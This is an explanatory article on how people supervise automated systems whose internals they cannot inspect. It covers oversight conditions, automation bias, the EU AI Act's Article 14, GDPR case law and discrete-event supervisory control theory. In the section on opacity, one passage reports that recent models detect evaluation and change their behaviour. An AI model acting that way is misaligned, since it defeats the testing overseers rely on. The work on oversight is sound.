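# Human oversight of automated systems that the supervisor cannot inspect

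## What it means to supervise a system from outside

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can step in when something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and airlines rely on it, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for systems that could do serious harm. Three parties share the work. A provider develops the system and puts it on the market, a deployer uses it, and a supervisor assigned by the deployer watches it in operation and can intervene.

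Supervisors rarely see a system's internal state, which is whatever in it determines the next output, such as intermediate calculations, memory, or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). They work from outputs, logs, alarms and effects in the world. A welfare clerk sees a risk score. Someone supervising a driverless car from a control room sees camera pictures and the car's speed. Someone supervising a software agent (a program that carries out long tasks such as booking travel or changing code) sees a list of its actions.

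*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It describes a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. Because oversight must be deliberate, noticing an error by chance does not count. The deployer has to designate people, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so signed review forms are weak evidence of success.

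A hypothetical benefits agency buys a system that scores claims for likely fraud. The system makes 10,000 decisions a day, paying a claim when the score is low and holding it when the score is high. One per cent of the decisions, or 100 a day, are wrong, so some honest claimants wait for money the agency owes them and some fraudulent claims go through. The agency's staff see only the score and the case file. Nobody has told them what raises a score, and they cannot tell from the score which 100 decisions are wrong.

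### Observe, judge, intervene

Gaube and colleagues describe supervision as a control loop. Supervisors monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and act. Their action changes the task, which they then monitor again. If we group assessing and deciding as judgment, the loop has three steps, and each depends on what the supervisor can see.

Observing means looking for cues that something is wrong. A relevant cue has to exist and arrive in time, and the supervisor has to notice it and read it correctly. In the agency, one cue might be a high score on a claim that has not changed in years. Another might be a sudden jump in held claims from a single district. A clerk who reads case files one at a time will miss that jump, however carefully they read, because it appears only when someone counts across files.

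To judge an output, a supervisor needs something to compare it with. A clerk who sees a score of 87 would need to know how many claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent, and how much a wrongful hold harms a claimant. Without that information, the clerk can only compare the score with their own impression of the file, which the score has probably already influenced. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then focuses on the parts of the case that agree with it.

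To intervene, a supervisor needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that addresses the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. Intervention also depends on what the supervisor can see, because they have to predict what the action will do and then check whether it worked. When a clerk releases a wrongly held claim, one claimant gets paid, but the fault that caused the hold remains and the system will go on to hold similar claims. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone with access to the design retrains or rebuilds the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A clerk who cannot repair the fault needs a way to report it to people who can.

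### Why the inside is out of reach

Researchers call a system "opaque" when people cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning. A slightly different division is more useful to a supervisor choosing a remedy: the provider may keep the internal state secret, the state may be available but in a form no person can read, or the supervisor may be too far away or too short of time to use information that a better-placed person could.

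If a system is opaque because its method is secret, disclosure can fix that. If the agency's fraud score comes from a formula with twenty inputs, for example, the provider could print it on one page. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts consult to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method because the developer protected it as a trade secret. The court still allowed the tool, but required written warnings about its limits and forbade judges to treat the score as decisive. Rost argues that the obstacle was legal, since any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) groups secrecy with poor documentation and bad interface design as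 "accidental" opacity, which organisations can and should reduce.

Disclosure is much less helpful for a large neural network. A deployer may have every weight on its own servers, but the weights are only a very long list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. Researchers can now extract features from models with billions of parameters, but Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that matter most to safety.

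Researchers disagree about how unreadable neural networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that much of what looks tangled in them has a logic that researchers have misread. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats, and Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that the two have in common. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, also cites two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of DeepMind also disagrees with Cammarata, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right, reading neurons would remain specialist work that a clerk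 with a queue of claims could not do.

A supervisor who cannot inspect a system can only manage it from outside, by testing its behaviour and limiting its use. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* describes a hospital that restricts the autonomous use of a chest X-ray model and documents each diagnostic decision. However, Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, which weakens outside testing, and that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this. Rost also offers a broader hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, that disclosure becomes less effective as systems outgrow their overseers.

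Distance and lack of time can keep supervisors from understanding a system even when it is simple and open to inspection. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) emphasises that opacity is relative to the person looking, so a developer may see plainly what the person on duty cannot. Lack of training has much the same effect as distance, but lack of time is harder to make up for. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once can't do that. The remedies are earlier warnings, better training, more time to decide, or a machine that responds by itself. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge insisted on reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. She concluded that nobody should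 build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

These obstacles can occur together. Even if the agency wins disclosure of the scoring formula, it still has 10,000 decisions a day to review. A clerk who spends about ten minutes on each file gets through fifty a day, so checking them all would take 200 clerks.

### Approving and watching

Organisations often describe their safeguard as a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers two different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. Involvement is constitutive when the process cannot produce a decision without the person, and corrective when the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper reserves "in the loop" for constitutive involvement, which it compares to a gate,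 and "on the loop" for corrective involvement, which it compares to a switch.

Whether a supervisor has the power to approve decisions or only to veto them depends on what happens if the supervisor does nothing. If a fraud system holds a claim only after a clerk clicks "approve", the clerk has approval power. If it holds the claim after thirty minutes unless a clerk objects, the clerk has only a veto. An influential scale of automation lists approval and veto as neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. The difference shows when the supervisor is absent, because work awaiting approval piles up and somebody notices, while decisions subject only to a veto continue unsupervised.

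Requiring human approval may not make a system safer. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day without reading fully performs the constitutive role, in which the process needs a person's action to proceed, but reduces no risk. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for a corrective role, held by someone who is systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce risk substantially. A clerk who reads each file carefully before approving it presumably protects claimants, but on their account holds two conflicting roles, running the process and checking it. Having to keep the work moving takes away some of the distance that checking requires. Where the agency cannot spare a second person, they suggest an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or a display that shows where the clerk's judgment differs from a separate benchmark. Their argument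 is conceptual and does not establish how many errors the conflict causes clerks to miss.

A supervisor who watches a system live can stop a decision before it takes effect, whereas one who reads the logs each week can only improve later decisions. People can also set limits in advance. Nobody can correct a car's emergency braking while it happens, but a person can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux think this approach may still work for software agents whose speed, opacity and scale prevent live supervision.

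### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

A supervisor can hold the right position and still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if the supervisor has causal power, knowledge (which they call "epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the supervisor's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a factory robot, this may require a stop button. With a tool that ranks university applicants, it might be enough for the supervisor to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

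The knowledge condition requires a supervisor to know enough about the situation: that a risk is present, which action would reduce it, and what else that action would do. This condition bears most directly on supervision from outside, but it is less demanding than it seems, because inspecting a system's internal state is only one way to gain this knowledge. Suppose a clerk knew that the fraud system tends to make mistakes about people who have recently moved house, and could check and release their claims. The clerk would know enough about that risk without seeing the system's weights, and a complete file of them would not help.

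Self-control is the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it through. It is undermined by exhaustion and by work so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A hiring manager who is also responsible for fairness may lack this motivation if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. Requiring a written report for every override can have a similar effect, because staff who doubt that they could justify an override may let a bad output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on these conditions, concedes that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

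Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An agency that gives its clerks neither information nor authority therefore cannot fairly hold them responsible for the 100 wrong decisions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since it varies with the setting, and this limits what an assessor can do with the definition alone. An assessor can still look for the four conditions before anyone is harmed, but someone has to measure separately whether harm occurs.

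### What monitoring does to people

People who only watch a system gradually lose both knowledge and self-control. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A clerk may hold a claim because its score is high, even though the file shows nothing wrong, or miss a fraudulent claim because its score is low. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

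Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs require practice that automation takes away. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual is wrong, when they need more skill than average. Knowledge of the process also fades, because it develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

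Monitoring is difficult even when it is the supervisor's only task. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that alarms must do the basic monitoring, and then asked who would notice a broken alarm. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power, and the autopilot masked the effect by lowering the opposite wing. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and fell into a steep descent.

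Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking the computer is an "impossible task" for the operator. A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and consider more factors at once, so no operator can verify in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what the operator should judge by.

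Bainbridge's paper concerns process plants and cockpits, where a bad decision often shows on the instruments within minutes. In a benefits office, the loss of manual skill hardly matters, but the loss of knowledge may well be worse than in a plant or cockpit, since a clerk who lets a fraudulent claim through may never hear of it and so learns nothing from the mistake. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and research in which practice on deliberate errors made people better at spotting them. Bainbridge proposed a spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of failure.

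The agency's system is one of these successful systems, with an error rate of 1%. If every file is equally likely to contain an error, a clerk who reads fifty files a day will see no wrong decisions on about six days in ten (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). A colleague who accepts every score without reading the files will be right 99% of the time.

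## What the law asks of providers, deployers and supervisors

Two European Union laws apply to the benefits agency and its fraud score. The AI Act regulates how providers build high-risk systems and how deployers run them, and its Article 14 requires human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives claimants a right not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Both laws bind organisations. A clerk who misses an error may have to answer to an employer, but Article 14 places no duty on the clerk personally.

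### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, so a simple formula with twenty inputs may fall outside it. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU product law already requires a third party to assess, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, policing, credit and public benefits. The agency's system very probably falls under Annex III, since it determines whether claimants receive their money.

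Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system stays in the high-risk class even if a clerk makes the final decision. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and human involvement "has no effect" on it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly, as saying that adding a person does not help if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft's section on human involvement does not make this distinction, so even a supervisor's power to overturn every output does not change the system's class. Once a system is in the class, that power matters for complying with Article 14.

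Providers can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for someone else's assessment. The clerk's role can be evidence of how limited the task is. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that finds the relevant legal provisions for an official could qualify, but one that evaluates the specific case could not, because its output plays a decisive role in the assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and this includes fraud scoring. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among several software agents, because the draft guidelines treat linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret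 the Act authoritatively.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, lists five abilities that the system must give its supervisors. None requires the supervisor to access the system's internal state, but all depend on information that somebody has to gather by building or testing the system.

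The first ability, in clause (a), is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A clerk would need to know how often the score is wrong and for which kinds of claimant. They would also need totals across files, such as the number of claims held in each district. The provider can measure error rates by comparing past scores with outcomes, without interpreting the model's weights. But good documents will not help the clerk notice a fault that leaves no trace in outputs or logs.

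Clause (b) requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. This is a modest requirement given how large the effect can be. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A warning during training might satisfy the clause, but a clerk would learn more from a record of the wrong scores they personally accepted.

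Under clause (c), supervisors must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Suppose a claim scores 87. The score could be a probability, in which case about 87 of every 100 such claims should turn out to be fraudulent, or a rank, which means only that the claim looks more suspicious than 87% of the others. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, only about 15% of the claims in the top 13% would be fraudulent, even if the ranking placed every fraudulent claim there (2 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.15). A clerk who mistook the rank for a probability would badly overestimate the risk. One line in the manual explaining the score could prevent this mistake without any inspection of the model.

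Clause (d) covers the power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clerk needs a working control, permission to use it, enough time to read the file, and some independent evidence about the claim. Reversing an output also requires that somebody can undo its effects. The agency can release a held payment a month late, but this may not help a claimant who has lost a flat over unpaid rent. Bauer points out that neither a client nor a regulator can easily verify the ability to override. They can see that the deployer assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would overrule a wrong score.

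The last ability, in clause (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. Since these are alternatives, a provider could apparently satisfy the clause with a stop-only control. The supervisor has to see the danger in time to act, and then see that the system has stopped. The supervisor does not need to know the system's internal state at that moment, though the engineers who design the halt may well need to. The Act does not define "safe state", but a halt that froze all of the agency's payments would hardly be safe.

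All five abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a separate paragraph ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so providers have some discretion. A live stop button is of little use for a tool that ranks university applications overnight if staff can discard the ranking in the morning. A software agent that can spend money without asking needs much more oversight. The provider first judges what is proportionate, but a market surveillance authority can disagree. Providers still cannot leave oversight out, because the basic requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is in its own paragraph, without that qualification.

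### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms this is a gate, because the deployer cannot act on the match if the two people do nothing. They need to see the captured image and the reference image, and knowing how often similar matches have been wrong would help them. Seeing the network's weights would not help them judge whether the two images show the same person.

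How much the second person adds depends on whether the two reviewers check the match "separately", as the Act requires. If each reviewer independently misses one false match in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer knows what the first decided, or both simply trust the system, the benefit could almost disappear. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers and suggests that an automatic log entry for each verification could be sufficient proof. An assessor should therefore find out whether the second reviewer could see the first one's answer.

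The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception applies only where the two-person requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a police force must be able to name the law it relies on. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

### Who owes what to whom

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. The provider may build some of those measures into the system and leave others to the deployer.

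Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system in operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither the provider nor the agency can make oversight effective alone. An override button is of little use if the agency reprimands clerks who press it, and even a well-trained clerk with full authority can do little if the provider never measured where the score is inaccurate.

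According to the European Commission, a deployer legally becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An agency that turned a general chatbot into a tool for assessing claims would then also have a provider's design and documentation duties.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The agency might have to tell a claimant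 that a high score triggered the hold, and which facts counted against the claim. It must do so even if only the provider knows what raises a score, so it would be wise to secure that information in the purchase contract.

### Data protection law and three court rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies whether the system is a simple formula or a neural network. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025,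 so deployers should check the current text.

Baum and Laux note that many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR to require a person within the decision process, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns someone who can correct the process from outside. An agency that makes a clerk approve every hold may therefore satisfy Article 22 but still lack the oversight that Article 14 requires. The clerk's signature may not be enough even for Article 22, because guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

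In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, and banks use the figure to decide whether to lend. The agency argued that the banks took the decisions. The Court reasoned that this view would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain a score that the bank could not explain.

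The case involved two separate companies, but a court might apply similar reasoning to a clerk who almost always follows the score. The acceptance rate alone would be weak evidence, because if a system is right 99% of the time, a careful clerk will also accept about 99% of its outputs. Someone would have to look at what the clerk does with the 1% that are wrong.

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022) comes closest to the problem of supervising a system that nobody can inspect. It concerned a directive under which national units screen air passengers' booking data against databases and "pre-determined" criteria. The directive requires a person to review each match before the authorities act on it. In 2018 and 2019, this review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were false positives. The Court held that the directive rules out self-learning systems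 that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could make the human review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective way to challenge the result in court.

The ruling interprets the word "pre-determined" in one directive, so it does not ban machine learning from other high-risk uses. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not change its own criteria, but the Court's concern about opacity applies equally to it. A reviewer who can learn nothing about the grounds for a match needs other evidence about the passenger to judge whether the match is justified.

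*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) dealt with what an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found their creditworthiness inadequate. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court read this as a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

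The United Kingdom has relaxed the rule on automated decisions but kept the test of human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Organisations can take most solely automated decisions without meeting one of the EU's exceptions, provided they inform the person, hear their view, and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely open and lets ministers specify by regulation what qualifies, though approving scores without reading them presumably would not.

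### Does the AI Act require explainable models?

A model is explainable if a person can follow its reasoning or if it comes with a method for giving reasons for its outputs. If the Act strictly requires explainable models, it could exclude many neural networks from high-risk uses.

The strict reading has some support. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. A recital states that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, and *Ligue des droits humains* shows that the Court takes opacity seriously as a threat to human review.

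The operative text is weaker, however. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those that are "available". Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's capacity to explain its output "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have none. Article 86 concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a deployer can often describe without knowing how the model computed its score. The 2026 amendments also created a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, with entries for machine learning on images and text, generative AI and agents. The list sets no requirements for the systems, but it strongly suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude these technologies.

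Clause (a) requires that the clerk be able to learn what the system's limits are and when it is behaving abnormally. Usable output is therefore not enough if "usable" means only that the clerk can act on it. A bare score next to two buttons is easy to use, but the clerk cannot learn either of these things from it.

The text is best read as requiring the provider to give supervisors the five abilities by whatever means work for that system. For the fraud score, it may be enough to tell clerks which kinds of claimants the score gets wrong, such as people who have recently moved house. If the errors follow no known pattern and the file contains nothing to compare the score with, the provider needs an explanation that helps, a narrower permitted use, or a different model. This reading is not settled, since Article 14 does not yet apply and no court has had to choose between interpretations.

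### Dates, machinery and missing standards

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in Annex III, the rules on classification and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk under product law, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

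The duties do not apply to a system that a provider puts on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. If one copy is lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. For systems intended for use by public bodies, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Our agency could therefore buy its fraud system in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and have almost three more years before the oversight duty applied.

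The amending Regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply to Annex III until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a claimant can use it yet. The only related duty already in force is a mild one on AI literacy, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Lawmakers have added that they need not guarantee any particular level.

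The Act now groups machinery with cars, trains and aircraft, to which its high-risk requirements apply only through each sector's own legislation. Article 14 therefore does not directly bind the maker of a driverless car, and it no longer directly binds the maker of an AI-controlled forklift. The European Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the provider's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, but need not reflect Article 26. A factory's duty to put a competent supervisor in charge would therefore have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

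Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves workers in limbo for two years. Other products under the Act's direct regime also have until August 2028, so the delay is not unique to machinery. Their stronger point is that nobody yet knows how completely the new requirements will reproduce the old ones. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but these standards cannot create protections that the legislation lacks.

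Those standards are late as well. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities must presume that a system following it complies unless they can prove otherwise, according to the European Commission. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. In November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about the drafting, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

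Two of the missing standards matter directly to supervisors. The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The draft would require systems to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor them. The records should let an authority or the provider verify that the system operated within its intended purpose and in the version the provider placed on the market. A log could meet that requirement without including the reasons for any individual score.

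The other draft, prEN 18229-3, covers transparency and human oversight. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, describes it as a set of terms, requirements and guidance mainly for providers in any sector. The draft was still in development in October 2026. Until the Official Journal lists a finished version, a provider has to use its own evidence to show that supervisors can do what Article 14 requires.

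## Working out which dangers can be seen from outside

Article 14 requires that a supervisor be able to notice anomalies and intervene, but some dangers give no outward sign before they do harm. Training and a better override button do not help against them. An organisation can often identify these dangers before deployment using a control theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began developing in the early 1980s. Their survey of the theory, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), covers systems that change in distinct steps, such as production lines and communication networks. The theory's main result concerns what a supervisor can prevent when they see only some of the steps and can block only some of them.

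### Events, blocks and projection

An event is a single step, such as a machine breaking down or an agency paying a claim. A history is a sequence of events. L is the set of all histories the system could produce, including unfinished ones. If s is a history and e is an event, then se is the history s followed by e.

Controllable events are those that the supervisor can block. Breakdowns and lost messages are typical uncontrollable events. Observable events are those that the supervisor sees happen. An event can have one property without the other. For example, a clerk sees a new claim arrive but cannot block it, and may be able to switch off a nightly data update without ever seeing it run.

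The projection, P, deletes every unobservable event from a full history, leaving what the supervisor sees. Suppose the fraud system loads a record, computes a score, displays the score and pays the claim, and the clerk sees only the last two events. Then P(load, compute, display, pay) = (display, pay). Two histories s and s′ look alike to the supervisor if P(s) = P(s′).

In the theory, a supervisor is a rule, V, that determines which events may happen next, given what the supervisor has seen so far. The rule must always permit uncontrollable events. It must also give the same decision after histories that look alike, which Zhang and Cai (2017), in *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, write as

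P(s) = P(s′) ⇒ V(s) = V(s′).

The same constraint applies to a human clerk, who cannot treat two cases differently because of something the clerk cannot see. A supervisor of this kind can only block events. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) call it a "disabling agent" in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. Later work, such as Tong and Cai's *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), also covers supervisors that can force an event to happen.

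### The theorem

The specification, K, is the set of histories that the organisation is willing to accept. K is a non-empty part of L, and if it contains a history, it also contains every earlier stage of that history. To enforce K exactly, a supervisor must prevent every history outside K and permit every history inside it. The theorem states when this is possible:

A supervisor who sees only P(s) can enforce K exactly if and only if K is controllable and observable.

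The concept of observability comes from *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988). Wonham and colleagues also credit the theorem to a paper that Cieslak and three co-authors published the same year.

K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. In symbols, for every uncontrollable event u:

s ∈ K and su ∈ L ⇒ su ∈ K.

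Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe a robot that can reach its goal by several routes. On one route, a disturbance may push the robot into a danger zone. Nobody can block the disturbance, so the supervisor has to close that route before the disturbance can occur, even though the robot would sometimes get through safely. A software agent that releases new versions of a program can present the same problem. If an incident freezes all releases after a rollout has started, the new version may still go live. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, found that safe deployment then requires a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has started, and they provide one by splitting the rollout into two phases.

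K is observable if the supervisor never needs to make different decisions after histories that look alike. In symbols, for every controllable event c and all s and s′ in K:

P(s) = P(s′), sc ∈ K and s′c ∈ L ⇒ s′c ∈ K.

If an event c is acceptable after a history s, and c can also happen after another history that looks the same to the supervisor, then c must be acceptable there too. This condition requires less than full knowledge of the system. The supervisor does not need to tell two histories apart if the same decision suits both, so most of the system's internal state can stay hidden without making supervision worse.

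A supervisor that cannot achieve exactly K may still be able to keep the system safe. If K is controllable but not observable, the supervisor can do this by blocking more than necessary, which also prevents some harmless operation. If K is not controllable, the supervisor has to block something earlier. If there is nothing earlier to block, no supervisor can prevent the danger, even one that can see everything the system does.

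### Two histories that look alike

Suppose the fraud system sometimes loads a claimant's income record from last year instead of this year's (fault f). The system then displays a score of 12 (event d), and the agency pays the claim (event p). The same score and payment also occur without the fault. The payment is harmful only after the fault, because the agency pays too much and later demands the money back from someone who has spent it. The clerk can neither see nor block f, can see but not block d, and can both see and block p.

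The two complete histories are dp and fdp. The agency wants to permit dp and to stop fdp before the payment, so K contains d, dp, f and fd (and the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet) but not fdp. K is controllable, since only a payment leads out of it and the clerk can block payments. But K is not observable, because P(d) and P(fd) are both d. The clerk sees the same thing in both cases and so has to block both payments or allow both, although only the payment in dp is acceptable.

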